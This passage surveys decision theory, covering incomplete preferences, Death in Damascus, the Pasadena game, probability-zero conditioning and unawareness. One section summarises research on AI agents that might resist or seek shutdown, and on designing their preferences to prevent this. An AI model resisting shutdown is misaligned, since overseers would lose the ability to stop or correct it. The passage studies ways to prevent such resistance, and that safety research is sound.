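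A complete ranking of this kind can still violate independence. Suppose one ticket pays 1 in the first of two states and another pays 1 in the second, and nobody knows how likely either state is. The agent may treat the tickets as equally good. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives an expected payoff of one half in either state, while tossing a coin between two copies of the first ticket leaves the payoff as uncertain as before. The agent may therefore prefer the first coin toss, though independence requires the two to be equally good. Because Hammond's premises imply independence, this agent must violate at least one of them even though it can rank every pair.

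The method fills gaps caused by uncertain beliefs. It assumes the agent can already rank any two outcomes that are certain, so it doesn't help a keeper who knows everything about the cottage and the boat but still can't compare them.

In *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, Nakamura and Yanagita (2025) study agents that only partly satisfy completeness and transitivity. One such agent counts option f as at least as good as option g if at least one probability in its set supports that judgment. Its preferences are complete but may not be transitive. Under this rule, with a probability range of 0.3 to 0.5, the keeper would be indifferent between opening the sluice and leaving it shut, even if opening became slightly better.

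Their more general model resembles a panel of advisers, each with a set of probabilities. Suppose one engineer puts the chance of a real fault between 0.3 and 0.5, and another between 0.35 and 0.6. The first test asks whether at least one engineer finds an option at least as good as the alternative under every probability in that engineer's range. The second asks whether every engineer finds it at least as good under at least one probability in their own range. Each test gives the option's advantage over the alternative as a number, and the option passes if that number is not negative.

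| Test | Opening the sluice | Leaving it shut |
|---|---|---|
| One engineer, every probability | −10 | −5 |
| Each engineer, some probability | 5 | 10 |
| Average of the two | −2.5 | 2.5 |

If an option must pass both tests, neither option does, and the keeper can't compare them. If passing one test is enough, both options qualify, and the keeper is indifferent between them. Nakamura and Yanagita prove that, within their model, accepting either test corresponds to completeness. Requiring both corresponds to a weak form of transitivity, under which an uncertain option can't reverse the ranking of two certain ones. The average can describe an agent with both properties, and here it favours leaving the sluice shut.

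### Incomplete preferences in artificial agents

Researchers have recently asked whether people should build AI agents that can find options incomparable. Wang argues that current agents designed as optimisers can't recognise a hard choice. Many of these agents combine their objectives in a weighted sum, which always produces a ranking. A self-driving car's planner may add up scores for safety, comfort and progress, using weights that engineers tuned in test scenarios and nobody defends as ethical judgments.

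Other systems list the options that can't be improved on one objective without a loss on another. Wang's example is a study of liver transplants that simulated hundreds of allocation policies and left the final choice to policymakers. But such a list can contain equally good options, incomparable options, and pairs where one is clearly better, and it doesn't distinguish these cases. Wang suggests that an ensemble of models might recognise hard choices. Resolving them by deliberation would be more difficult, because the agent would need the autonomy to change its own objectives, and it is unclear whether people should want that.

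AI training data can also hide incomparability. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) note that people who compare a language model's answers usually have to pick a winner. Someone who finds two answers incomparable may pick differently on different days, and the system may then model them as irrational. In the paper's model, an assistant always leaves a fully rational person in control, but it may not if the person seems less than rational. They therefore want systems to allow for incomplete human preferences.

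Thornley has proposed giving an agent incomplete preferences so that it doesn't resist being shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a version in which developers train agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. If an agent were indifferent between a short history and a long one, a small bonus could give it a reason to seek or avoid shutdown. If it instead found the two histories incomparable, it may still have no preference after the bonus, as the small-improvement test shows. Wentworth and Lorell's argument threatens this proposal because an agent that completed its preferences would lose this protection. Petersen's results are meant to answer that argument.

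*Revisiting the shutdown problem* raises a different doubt by pointing out that the theorem it examines describes an agent's preferences before anyone has asked it to shut down. Once someone gives that order, an agent that cares about human preferences has learned something about them, so it is unlikely to be indifferent between obeying the order and trying to avoid it. Such an agent has less need for incomplete preferences, but this argument doesn't apply to an agent that doesn't care what people want.

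Benavoli and colleagues prefer to give shutdown instructions absolute priority over the agent's other tasks. Such an agent could rank obeying above disobeying in every case, but a single ordinary utility scale could not represent its preferences, because no finite gain on a task would make up for disobedience.

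## Fully described situations where standard rules give no answer

Gaps have sources other than incomparable options. An agent can have a utility for every outcome, know every option and every state, and still get no answer. Each choice may give the agent a reason to make a different one, or the expected utility may have no definite value. For any option the agent names, there may be a better one, or the calculation may require dividing by zero.

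### Choices that undermine themselves

In a story that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper used in 1978, a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting, because Death's appointment book had listed Aleppo all along. Suppose the man knows that Death filled in the book weeks ago, using very reliable predictions of where he would be. He cannot change the entry, and he survives only if it is wrong. Dying has a utility of −10 and surviving 0.

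| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −10 | 0 |
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | −10 |

If p is the probability that Death is in Aleppo, causal decision theory values going there at −10p and staying in Damascus at −10(1 − p). A man who thinks the book probably lists Damascus should therefore leave. But once he expects to leave, he has evidence that the book lists Aleppo, so staying looks better. Once he expects to stay, leaving looks better again.

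Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, doesn't see this as a gap. At each moment, causal decision theory endorses whichever option is best by the man's current beliefs, and if he runs out of time, he should take the option it endorses then. Armendt accepts that the man can foresee regretting his choice, because he would regret going to either city.

The gap appears if permissible acts must also be ratifiable. An act is ratifiable if it has the highest expected utility on the supposition that the agent has chosen it. *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) recounts that Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*. If Death's predictions are perfect and the man has chosen Aleppo, Aleppo is worth −10 and Damascus 0. If he has chosen Damascus, the values are reversed. Neither act is ratifiable, so a rule that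 permits only ratifiable acts gives no answer.

One repair allows deliberation to end in indecision. When p is one half, both cities are worth −5. Skyrms values indecision as the average of the options the agent is torn between, which is also −5, so the man has no reason to lean either way. Armendt explains that a man who keeps shifting towards whichever option looks better will, under plausible assumptions, end up in this state. He still has to go somewhere, and Schwarz points out in *Dicing with death* that something other than deliberation must break the tie.

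Indecision is worth −5 only if Death can't foresee how the tie will break. If Death can, Schwarz argues, an undecided man is certain to die, so his indecision is worth −10. He still doesn't know where Death is, so firmly deciding on either city would seem to give him an even chance of surviving, worth −5. Both cities look better than indecision, but as soon as he settles on one, the other looks better.

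Schwarz makes the problem more vivid by supposing that Death predicts firm decisions correctly only 60% of the time, but always predicts correctly what an undecided person will end up doing.

| The man's state | Its value | What looks better |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided | −10 | Either city, at −5 |
| Decided on Aleppo | −6 | Damascus, at −4 |
| Decided on Damascus | −6 | Aleppo, at −4 |

In a comment on Schwarz's essay, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow replied that an equilibrium always exists, however one lists the options, because of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. In the simplest case, a rule turns the man's current probability of leaving into a revised one, without sudden jumps. Since both probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the rule must leave at least one probability unchanged.

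Gallow then adds indecision to the first table as a third option, worth −10 wherever Death is. In the only equilibrium, this option has probability zero and each city has probability one half. But a man with those probabilities seems to be just as undecided as one who chose the third option, so the theory both requires and forbids the same state. Gallow concludes that indecision should not count as an option.

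Schwarz agrees that the balanced state isn't a further option, but thinks deliberation can still end there, and that its value must then include any punishment it attracts. The balanced state is an equilibrium only if its value is the average of the two cities' values, and this average leaves out Death's ability to foresee the tie-break. Gallow and Schwarz do not dispute the theorem, but they disagree about whether the unchanged probability describes a state that the man would have no reason to leave.

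### Sums that depend on their order

Expected utility is a sum, and some infinite sums have no definite value. Nover and Hájek (2004) introduced the Pasadena game in *Vexing expectations* to show that this is a problem for decision theory. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n units of utility when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n when n is even. This outcome has probability 1/2ⁿ, so the powers of two cancel, and it contributes 1/n to the sum when n is odd and −1/n when n is even.

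| Toss of first heads | Probability | Payoff | Contribution to expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |

In the order of the tosses, the sum is 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which approaches the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. Now take the same terms in a different order, with two losses after each win:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − 1/10 − 1/12 + …

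Subtracting the first loss in each group from the win before it gives

1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/10 − 1/12 + …,

which is exactly half the original series, so the sum is now about 0.35. Taking two wins before each loss gives about 1.04, as Vallentyne and Lauwers (2014), in *Decision theory without finite standard expected value*, note.

Any other total is possible too, because the wins alone add up to infinity, and so do the losses. To reach 100, for example, one can add wins until the total passes 100, subtract losses until it falls below, and repeat. The overshoots shrink as the terms get smaller, so the running total approaches 100.

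Nover and Hájek imagine that someone has written the payoff for each outcome on a separate card, dropped the cards, and stacked them in a new order. The game is the same, and nothing in it requires the player to sort the cards before adding. The example challenges a defense someone might give of the rule, that the order of the tosses is the natural one.

The standard rule can fail to settle even a choice that seems easy. The Altadena game pays one unit more than the Pasadena game whatever happens, so a player offered both should choose Altadena. But neither game has a defined expected utility. In *Difference Minimizing Theory*, Meacham states the standard rule as permitting any act unless another has a higher expected utility, which makes both games permissible. If the rule instead required an act to have at least as high an expected utility as every alternative, neither game would be permissible.

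The philosopher Mark Colyvan's repair compares the games toss by toss before adding anything up. The relative expected utility of option A over option B is

p(S₁)·[u(A, S₁) − u(B, S₁)] + p(S₂)·[u(A, S₂) − u(B, S₂)] + …

Altadena pays 1 more than Pasadena in every state, and the probabilities add up to 1, so the weighted differences sum to 1 in any order. The repair doesn't help someone deciding whether to play Pasadena at all. If not playing is worth 0 in every state, the differences are the Pasadena payoffs, and the sum is undefined again. As Meacham states Colyvan's rule, it permits an act that does at least as well as every alternative and forbids one that does worse than some alternative. Playing meets neither condition, so the rule neither permits nor forbids it.

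Easwaran (2008), in *Strong and weak expectations*, offers a way to value a single game by what would happen over many plays. A game has a weak expectation v if the probability that the average payoff falls within any fixed margin of v approaches 1 as the number of plays grows. The Pasadena game has a weak expectation of about 0.69. Someone who commits in advance to enough plays, at slightly less than 0.69 each, will almost certainly come out ahead.

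Vallentyne and Lauwers explain how to calculate a weak expectation. First, very large payoffs must be rare enough that the probability of a payoff larger than x, multiplied by x, approaches zero as x grows. For the Pasadena payoff on toss n, this product is (2ⁿ/n) × (1/2ⁿ) = 1/n, which does approach zero. Then one sets all payoffs above some limit to zero, calculates the expected utility, and raises the limit. Raising the limit adds the payoffs in order of size, which for this game is the order of the tosses.

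The method therefore gives a reason for using one order, but it doesn't cover every game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes the Arroyo game, which produces the same series from payoffs of 2, −3, 4, −5, … with probabilities of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20, …. The probability of a payoff larger than 2 in absolute value is 1/2, and the probability of one larger than 3 is 1/3, so the product in the first test stays at 1 and the game has no weak expectation. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, adds that a weak expectation, even where it exists, may be a very poor guide to a single play.

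Combining the repairs closes more gaps, but not all of them. In *Making Ado Without Expectations*, Colyvan and Hájek find that neither relative expectations nor a rival theory by Paul Bartha solves all the relevant problems. Vallentyne and Lauwers build on Colyvan's and Easwaran's ideas, but still leave some gambles incomparable, even though the agent can rank every prize in them.

Another response is to exclude such games. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Savage's axioms imply an upper limit on utility, and the Pasadena payoffs have none. A person who satisfies the axioms could never face the game as described, so the axioms in effect rule the game out instead of giving an answer for it. Nover and Hájek reject both this limit on utility and a restriction to finitely many states.

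The Pasadena game matters even though no casino could offer it, because any option with even a tiny chance of leading to it has an undefined expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes an example from Hájek and Michael Smithson in which this prevents someone from choosing between pizza and Chinese food.

A diner could reply that the chance is exactly zero. Wilkinson (2026) takes that reply seriously in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* and offers a different argument, for people who want to maximise the expected total value of all lives, whenever they occur. Suppose life spreads to clusters so far apart that a disaster in one can't affect the others, and each cluster may die out or found new ones. The number of clusters could then grow so large that the possible good futures contribute an infinite amount to the expected value. If life in the clusters could equally well be miserable,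 the bad futures contribute an infinite negative amount, and the expected value is undefined.

If we give this model any positive probability, the expected value of every real option is undefined. Wilkinson argues that several existing fixes fail here, but that a stronger extension of expected value theory could still compare the options.

### No best option

Suppose someone must name a whole number and will then receive that many good days. Every day is equally good, however many there are. (The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar assumption about days in Heaven, since it isn't clear why they should lose value as they add up.) This person faces no uncertainty and can compare any two options, because more days are always better. But whatever number they name, the next number up would have been better.

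Complete and transitive preferences guarantee a top-ranked option only when the set of options is finite. Meacham's theory is likewise limited to decisions with finitely many acts. With infinitely many options, each may be worse than some other, so the rule "choose an option that is at least as good as every other" may give no answer.

Letting a coin choose the number seems to help. If the person tosses a coin until it lands heads and names 2ⁿ when this takes n tosses, the expected number of days is

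1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. These are the odds and prizes of the St. Petersburg game, an eighteenth-century puzzle. A rule that allows infinite expected utilities would rank this plan above naming any particular number. But half the time the person would get two days, when they could have had a million for certain. The plan isn't even the best of its kind, since naming 2ⁿ + 1 gives an extra day however the coin lands.

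One view is that nothing is permitted. If an option is permissible only when no available option is better, then naming any number is forbidden, because a larger number is always better. Keeping quiet is forbidden too, if it brings no days. This follows from a principle that works well elsewhere, but it forbids naming three million just as it forbids naming three. A defender can reply that three million still ranks higher, but the person already knew that and wanted to know where to stop.

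On the other view, any number that is good enough is permitted. A person who needs about 10,000 days to see their grandchildren grow up might treat every number from 10,000 upwards as permitted. One objection is that 10,001 would be better and no harder to say, but the same objection applies to every number, so it can't show that 10,000 is a worse place to stop than any other.

The threshold itself is harder to defend. Asking which threshold is best brings back the original problem, because a threshold of 10,001 guarantees more days than one of 10,000. The person therefore needs a reason for the threshold other than getting as many days as possible, such as wanting to see the grandchildren grow up. Simon's case for accepting good solutions doesn't provide one. His salesman settles for a good route because finding the shortest would take too long, but here the person gives up nothing to get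 an extra day.

If utility has an upper limit, "good enough" can be made more precise, although there is still no best option. Suppose n days are worth 100 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ), so each extra day adds less than the one before. Naming a larger number is always better, but the value never reaches 100. Ten days are already worth about 99.9, so someone who names ten gives up less than 0.1 compared with any larger number. If every day is worth the same, the total has no limit to approach.

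Practical limits can restore a best option. A person with one minute to write down a number, using a fixed set of symbols, can write only finitely many things, and one of them names the largest number. They may not be able to tell which one, and for some ways of describing numbers, no algorithm can find it in general.

### Conditioning on something with probability zero

The usual formula for updating on an observation gives no result if the observation had probability zero. Such observations can happen. If a dart lands at random on a line from 0 to 1, it hits some exact point, although the probability of hitting that point was zero.

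Selten and Hammond avoid such trouble by giving every possibility in their finite models a positive probability. This is impossible for the points on a line. At most ten points can have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on. All the points with positive probability can therefore be put in a list, possibly an infinite one, but a line has too many points for any such list.

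Now suppose an agent learns that both darts landed on the same point, without learning which point. A ticket costs 0.6 and pays 1 if the point is in the right half of the line. The agent needs the probability that the point is in the right half given that the darts coincide, and the formula gives 0/0.

A natural fix is to suppose that the darts landed very close together and let the gap shrink to zero. The result depends on how we define "close".

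| Meaning of "close" | Probability of the right half | Value of the ticket minus its price |
|---|---|---|
| The difference between the positions is nearly 0 | 1/2 | −0.1 |
| The ratio of the positions is nearly 1 | 3/4 | 0.15 |

If a near miss means a ratio within 1% of 1, the darts can be about 0.008 apart near 0.8 but only about 0.002 apart near 0.2, so near misses are more common on the right. The agent should refuse the ticket on one calculation and buy it on the other, although both describe the same event in the limit. As with the Pasadena game, the facts don't determine which calculation to use.

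Some theorists treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by division. The agent can then assign a probability to the right half given that the darts coincide, but the unconditional probabilities don't determine whether it should be 1/2 or 3/4. A less ambitious repair relies on the fact that no instrument can detect an exact coincidence. A sensor that compares positions to three decimal places shows only that the darts were within a certain distance of each other. That event has a positive probability, and how the sensor works determines which calculation to use.

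Evidential decision theory has the same difficulty with acts that the agent is certain it will not perform. Suppose an agent is certain that it will take £1 when £100 is also available, so that taking £100 has no defined expected utility. If an act is permissible unless another has a higher expected utility, the agent may take the £1, or do anything else it is certain it will do. If a permissible act must instead have an expected utility at least as high as that of every alternative, no act is permissible.

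Causal decision theory avoids this by using the probabilities of states without conditioning on the act, but the ratifiability test requires that conditioning. A man who is certain he will stay in Damascus can't use the usual formula to calculate the probability that Death is in Aleppo if he goes there. He could rely on what he knows about Death's accuracy, but then he is treating that conditional probability as basic.

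### Four verdicts on a missing answer

Schwarz's four possible verdicts on decisions without an equilibrium can be applied to the other cases as well.

| Verdict | What the agent gets | Does it give a total procedure? |
|---|---|---|
| Everything is forbidden | An empty set of options | No |
| The theory gives no verdict | Nothing | No |
| Permission is indeterminate | Options whose status is unsettled | Only with a further rule for choosing |
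| A backup rule applies | An option | Yes, if the rule covers every remaining case |

The first verdict is complete in that it assigns a status to every option. A judge can say that the man may not go to Aleppo and may not go to Damascus. But the verdict leaves him no permissible option. It is also hard to see what he did wrong, since he would have been at fault wherever he went.

The second verdict is weaker, and leaves the theory intact for the cases it was designed for. *The Credence Assumption*, a blog post, takes this approach to the Pasadena game. It treats decision theory as a tool for particular jobs, which people can set aside when it doesn't help. Nover and Hájek complain that the theory "goes silent when we want it to speak". How serious this problem is depends on how many cases it affects. If every real option carries some chance of an undefined payoff, the theory covers almost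 nothing.

It is reasonable to call a value indeterminate when several ways of calculating it seem equally legitimate. In *Perplexing expectations*, Hájek and Nover say that the current axioms leave the value of the Pasadena game indeterminate, and suggest that further axioms might settle it. Some choices are still clear despite this indeterminacy. If a player adds up the Pasadena and Altadena payoffs in the same order, Altadena comes out one unit ahead whenever the sums are finite, so choosing it is clearly right. But for the agent with the dart ticket, one calculation favours buying and the other favours refusing, and somebody or something still has to choose.

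For unstable decisions, a backup rule could be Armendt's advice to "just pick", which saves the time and effort of deliberating all the way to the balanced state. This is good advice when Death can't foresee how the man will pick. In Schwarz's version with the 60% success rate, the value depends on how he picks. If he leaves the choice to a chance process in his head, he is in the kind of indecision whose result Death always predicts, and the value is −10. If he firmly decides to stay where he is, he has a 40% chance of survival and the value is −6.

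In this case, a rule of staying put satisfies the weak form of the demand, and arguably the strong form too. The man has a good reason to make a firm decision, and he doesn't need a reason to prefer Damascus, because the argument for leaving it would apply equally to Aleppo if he chose to go there. A backup rule for the dart ticket is harder to justify. "Always use the difference between positions" gives an answer, but a rule that uses the ratio is just as defensible, and the two rules give different answers about whether to buy.

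Another question is whether backup rules should ever overrule a standard answer. Schwarz describes a case in which the god Dionysos has predicted whether a man will go to Aleppo, Damascus or Homs. If Dionysos predicted Aleppo or Damascus, there will be a mildly unpleasant party for the man in that city. If Dionysos predicted Homs, poison gas will fill Aleppo and Damascus. If the man goes to Homs, another god will torture him there, whatever Dionysos predicted.

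| | Predicted Aleppo | Predicted Damascus | Predicted Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Go to Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Go to Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

If the prediction is sure to be right, Homs is the only ratifiable choice. A man who has chosen it gets −20, and since Homs was predicted, he would have got −25 in either of the other cities. Schwarz can imagine defending this choice because the man can't undo the prediction, but is also tempted to call it crazy, because a man who chooses either of the other cities, as predicted, gets only −1.

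Schwarz tentatively suggests first evaluating "Aleppo or Damascus" as a single option. If the man goes to one of them and each is equally likely, both are worth −0.5 and Homs is worth −10, so the combined option is ratifiable and much better than Homs at −20. The man may then go to either city.

Gallow proposes choosing the option that gives the best news about how much difference the choice makes. Going to Homs makes things 5 units better than going elsewhere would have, while going to Aleppo or Damascus makes them 9 units better than going to Homs would have. Under both rules, the man should therefore avoid Homs. But if the gas were worth −30 instead of −25, going to Homs would make things 10 units better. Gallow's rule would then favor Homs, where he would be tortured, while Schwarz's would still favor going to the party.

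## Situations nobody has thought of

The man who meets Death in Damascus has a full description of his problem. He knows his options, what each could lead to, and exactly what he doesn't know. A canal keeper who has never thought of divers has no such description when a diver is working below the sluice. This is unawareness, which differs from thinking that a diver is unlikely or even impossible.

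Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, suggest a way to tell whether someone has ruled out a possibility or never thought of it. Suppose a passer-by remarks that there might or might not be a diver down there. The remark gives no evidence either way, so a keeper who had already ruled out divers has no reason to act differently, but one who had never thought of divers may go and look. The possibility need not be hard to imagine, since the keeper might have thought of it with another five minutes.

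A probability of zero can't represent unawareness, because anyone who assigns a probability to an event is thinking about it. Svetlova and van Elst (2014), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics*, quote the economist Burkhard Schipper's point that it makes no sense to say "I give this event probability zero because I am unaware of it".

### A state called "something else"

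The keeper could add one more state to the list to cover whatever the others leave out. The economist Mark Machina, whom Svetlova and van Elst (2012) quote in *How is Non-Knowledge Represented in Economic Theory?*, thinks this is the best that someone who expects the unexpected can do. But he warns that such a catch-all state has "a very ill-defined consequence". In Savage's framework an option assigns a consequence to every state, and nobody can say what consequence it assigns to this one.

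The table shows the utilities when the water is high, no boat is waiting and the lamp is lit. The letters a and b stand for the missing entries.

| | False alarm | Real fault | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the sluice | 100 | 0 | a |
| Leave everything shut | 60 | 60 | b |

Let q be the probability of "something else", and suppose that the chance of a real fault is 0.3 if one of the two familiar states obtains. Opening then has an expected utility of 70(1 − q) + qa, and leaving everything shut has 60(1 − q) + qb. Opening is better if

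10(1 − q) > q(b − a).

If every utility lies between 0 and 100, b can exceed a by at most 100. Opening is then better whenever q is below 1/11, or about 9%, whatever "something else" turns out to be, so the keeper can sometimes make a reasoned choice without specifying it.

This depends on the limits of 0 and 100, which came from the floods and drained canals that the keeper had already thought of. If opening the sluice could drown a diver, an outcome with a utility of −10,000, the keeper could ignore the catch-all state only if its probability were below about one in a thousand. The keeper therefore needs to know something about what the state contains to set the limits. A keeper who writes 50 in both blanks gets an answer and so meets the weak form of the demand, but has no reason for choosing 50.

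Peter Fishburn proposed another way to make the list exhaustive, which is to build the states out of options and consequences. For the keeper, each state would be a pair of utilities, one for opening the sluice and one for leaving it shut. The pair (100, 60) covers a false alarm and every other situation with the same results, including situations nobody has thought of. The list of states is complete if the lists of options and consequences are complete.

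Dekel and colleagues point out that Savage's theorem would then require the agent to rank every function from these states to consequences. Most of those functions describe options that nobody could offer. The keeper would also need a probability for a pair such as (0, 100) without any idea of what could cause it.

Sometimes a person can't even express "everything else" as a separate event. *Do You Know What I Mean?* (Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin, 2026) describes two people discussing the price of oil, one in dollars and the other in yuan. The first thinks a price below zero is a contradiction. The second knows that prices can be negative, as they briefly were early in the Covid pandemic. When the second says "below 200 yuan", the first can't make any statement broad enough to cover what the second means.

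Guerdjikova and colleagues fill this hole with an all-encompassing event, which includes everything the first person is aware of and possibly more. The person can't split this event into a familiar part and an unfamiliar part, and it may have no negation. So the person has no separate event to assign the probability q to.

### Consequences the agent has only half described

An agent may also think of every option and every state it cares about, but describe the states too coarsely. In an example from Dekel and colleagues, someone can buy an umbrella, save the money, or invest it in Haiti. The figures show the results in each of four states.

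| Option | Rain and a revolution | Rain only | A revolution only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Savings | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Investment in Haiti | −100 | 10 | −100 | 10 |

If the investor has never considered a revolution, the only states on their list are "rain" and "no rain". Each combines two more detailed states, one with a revolution and one without, as in Savage's account of "small worlds". The umbrella and the savings cause no difficulty, because their results depend only on the weather. For the investment, the theorist has to decide what number the investor has in mind.

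Salvatore Modica, Rustichini and Jean-Marc Tallon suggest that the investor takes it for granted that there will be no revolution, and so expects 10. In some settings, this amounts to giving a revolution probability zero. Paolo Ghirardato instead assigns the investment a set of possible results, −100 and 10, and values it at

α × (−100) + (1 − α) × 10 = 10 − 110α,

where α measures the investor's pessimism. If the chance of rain is one half, the umbrella is worth 5.5 and saving is worth 4, so investing is best only if α is below about 0.04.

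Ghirardato's formula lets an investor be cautious without assigning a probability to a revolution. But somebody has to supply the −100, and it is hard to see how an investor who has never thought of revolutions could. Dekel and colleagues regard this as the main gap in the proposal. A theorist could instead infer a single value from the investor's choices, but that value would not show how widely the results might vary. The range matters to someone choosing between a short contract and a long one, because the distant future is harder to foresee.

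### The theorem of Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini

In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (1998), the same three economists prove that the usual models have a deeper problem than missing numbers. In these models, an event is a set of states. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows that event E has happened, and U(E) is the set of states in which the agent is unaware of E. The theorem places three conditions on unawareness:

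- An agent who is unaware of an event does not know that it has happened, and does not know that they don't know this.
- An agent never knows, of any particular event, that they are unaware of it.
- An agent who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Under the second condition, a keeper can still know that there is something they haven't thought of, just not that it is a diver.

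Suppose the agent always knows whatever is true in every state, a common assumption called necessitation. Dekel and colleagues prove that such an agent is never unaware of anything. Another common assumption, monotonicity, is that an agent who knows one event also knows any event it implies. Under monotonicity, an agent who is unaware of even one event knows nothing.

The proof is short. Let D be the event that a diver is in the water, let ¬ mean "not", and let Ω be the set of all states. Then

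U(D) ⊆ U(U(D)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(D))) = ¬K(Ω),

where ⊆ means that every state in the first set is also in the second. If the keeper is unaware of divers, then by the third condition the keeper is unaware of being unaware of them. By the first condition, the keeper then doesn't know that they don't know of this unawareness. But by the second condition, "the keeper doesn't know that they are unaware of divers" is true in every state.

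A standard model identifies a claim with the set of states in which it is true, so it treats this convoluted claim as the same event as "the lamp is either lit or not", which is true in every state. A keeper who doesn't know one also doesn't know the other, but necessitation requires the keeper to know any claim that is true in every state. So there is no state in which the keeper is unaware of divers.

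Giving up both necessitation and monotonicity avoids this result, as Dekel and colleagues show with a three-state model. But the agent in their model can be aware of a claim and still fail to know an obvious truth about it. They therefore require that a keeper who is aware of divers at least know that if there is a diver, there is a diver. With this requirement and the three conditions, an agent who is unaware of even one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

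Some economists had hoped to model unawareness by letting agents reason less well. In one such model, Sherlock Holmes notices that the dog didn't bark and the cat didn't howl, and concludes that neither a man nor a dog broke in. Watson draws no conclusion from the silence and still considers a human intruder, a canine intruder and no intruder all possible. He may seem unaware of a human intruder, because he doesn't know that there was one and doesn't know that he doesn't know this. But he considers a human intruder possible, and if unawareness means having no knowledge of an event at any level, the model also implies that he is aware of being unaware of a human intruder.

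*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) disputes that the theorem establishes the claim in its title. It distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that there is no reason to think standard models can't represent two of them. Dekel and colleagues themselves set aside one everyday sense of "awareness". A doctor who had never heard of AIDS would know, if asked, that she didn't know what it was. Their conditions apply instead to a doctor who hasn't foreseen that such a disease could exist, which is the sense that matters for a procedure with a missing case.

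Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that an agent who is unaware of something already violates necessitation, so nobody can use necessitation to refute the standard model. He proposes a revised version of the standard model that allows unawareness. But the second result doesn't assume necessitation. Someone who keeps the three conditions and the standard model must also deny that awareness of a claim brings knowledge of the obvious truths about it.

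### Giving the agent a smaller list

Dekel and colleagues attribute the problem to using the same states as both the theorist's and the agent's descriptions of how the world might be. If the keeper has never thought of divers, the keeper's descriptions should not mention them.

*Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper, 2011) uses a model that Schipper developed with Aviad Heifetz and Martin Meier. The model has several sets of states, some more detailed than others. In the canal example, the detailed set might include the water, the boat, the lamp and the diver, while a coarser set leaves out the diver. In the coarser states, "there is a diver" is neither true nor false. This breaks one of the theorem's assumptions, and agents in the model can be unaware of some things while knowing others.

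The model also shows how unawareness could affect behaviour. Economists call an event null for an agent if changing what the agent would get in that event never changes the agent's preferences. For a keeper who is certain there is no diver, "there is a diver" is null, but "there is no diver" is not, because this keeper would value a ticket that pays £10 if there is no diver. For an unaware keeper, both events are null.

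Offering the keeper such a ticket would spoil the test because it would mention divers. In Schipper's example, someone considers buying a firm and may not know of all the liabilities in the fine print. The buyer can understand and choose the option "buy the firm" without having thought of all its consequences.

A line on the keeper's sheet works the same way. It applies whether or not there is a diver, even though whoever wrote it could not have had the diver in mind.

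### Paying to keep options open

David Kreps looked for signs of unforeseen possibilities in what people choose now. A person who suspects that something unexpected will happen may want to postpone some decisions. In his model, the agent first picks a set of options, called a menu, and later chooses one of them.

Kreps makes two assumptions, which Svetlova and van Elst set out. A menu is always at least as good as a smaller menu that it contains. And if adding some options to a menu is worth nothing, adding them to a larger version of the menu is worth nothing either. An agent who satisfies both ranks each menu x as if by the formula

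V(x) = Σₛ max U(b, s),

where the maximum is over the options b in the menu, and the sum is over a set of subjective states s. Nobody has to list these states beforehand, because the theorist infers them from the agent's preferences over menus.

Suppose a canal company is deciding what to hire for the winter, and these utilities represent its preferences:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pump | 10 | 0 |
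| Crane | 2 | 6 |

The pump alone is worth 10 + 0 = 10, the crane alone is worth 2 + 6 = 8, and having both is worth 10 + 6 = 16. If the company were sure it would want the pump, the crane would add nothing. That it prefers having both shows that it allows for circumstances in which the crane would be more useful, even if nobody at the company can name them.

But the inferred states are not unique. Dekel and colleagues describe someone who cares only about how many of the options c, d and e are on a menu. Either half of the following table represents this person's preferences.

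| Option | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | t₁ | t₂ | t₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| e | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

With the first three states, menus of one, two and three options are worth 1, 2 and 3. With the last three, they are worth 3, 5 and 6. All six states together also give the right ranking, so the number of states doesn't measure how much the person worries about surprises. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini later found a version in which menus can contain lotteries and the set of states is unique.

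Telling unforeseen possibilities from ordinary uncertainty is harder. A company that foresees both a flood and a sunken barge in detail, but doesn't know which will happen, would also want both machines. In their survey, Dekel and colleagues admit that nobody had yet found a thought experiment in which people who face unforeseen possibilities clearly behave differently. The formula also covers only menus made from a fixed list of options, so it can justify hiring both the crane and the pump but can't value a machine that nobody has thought of.

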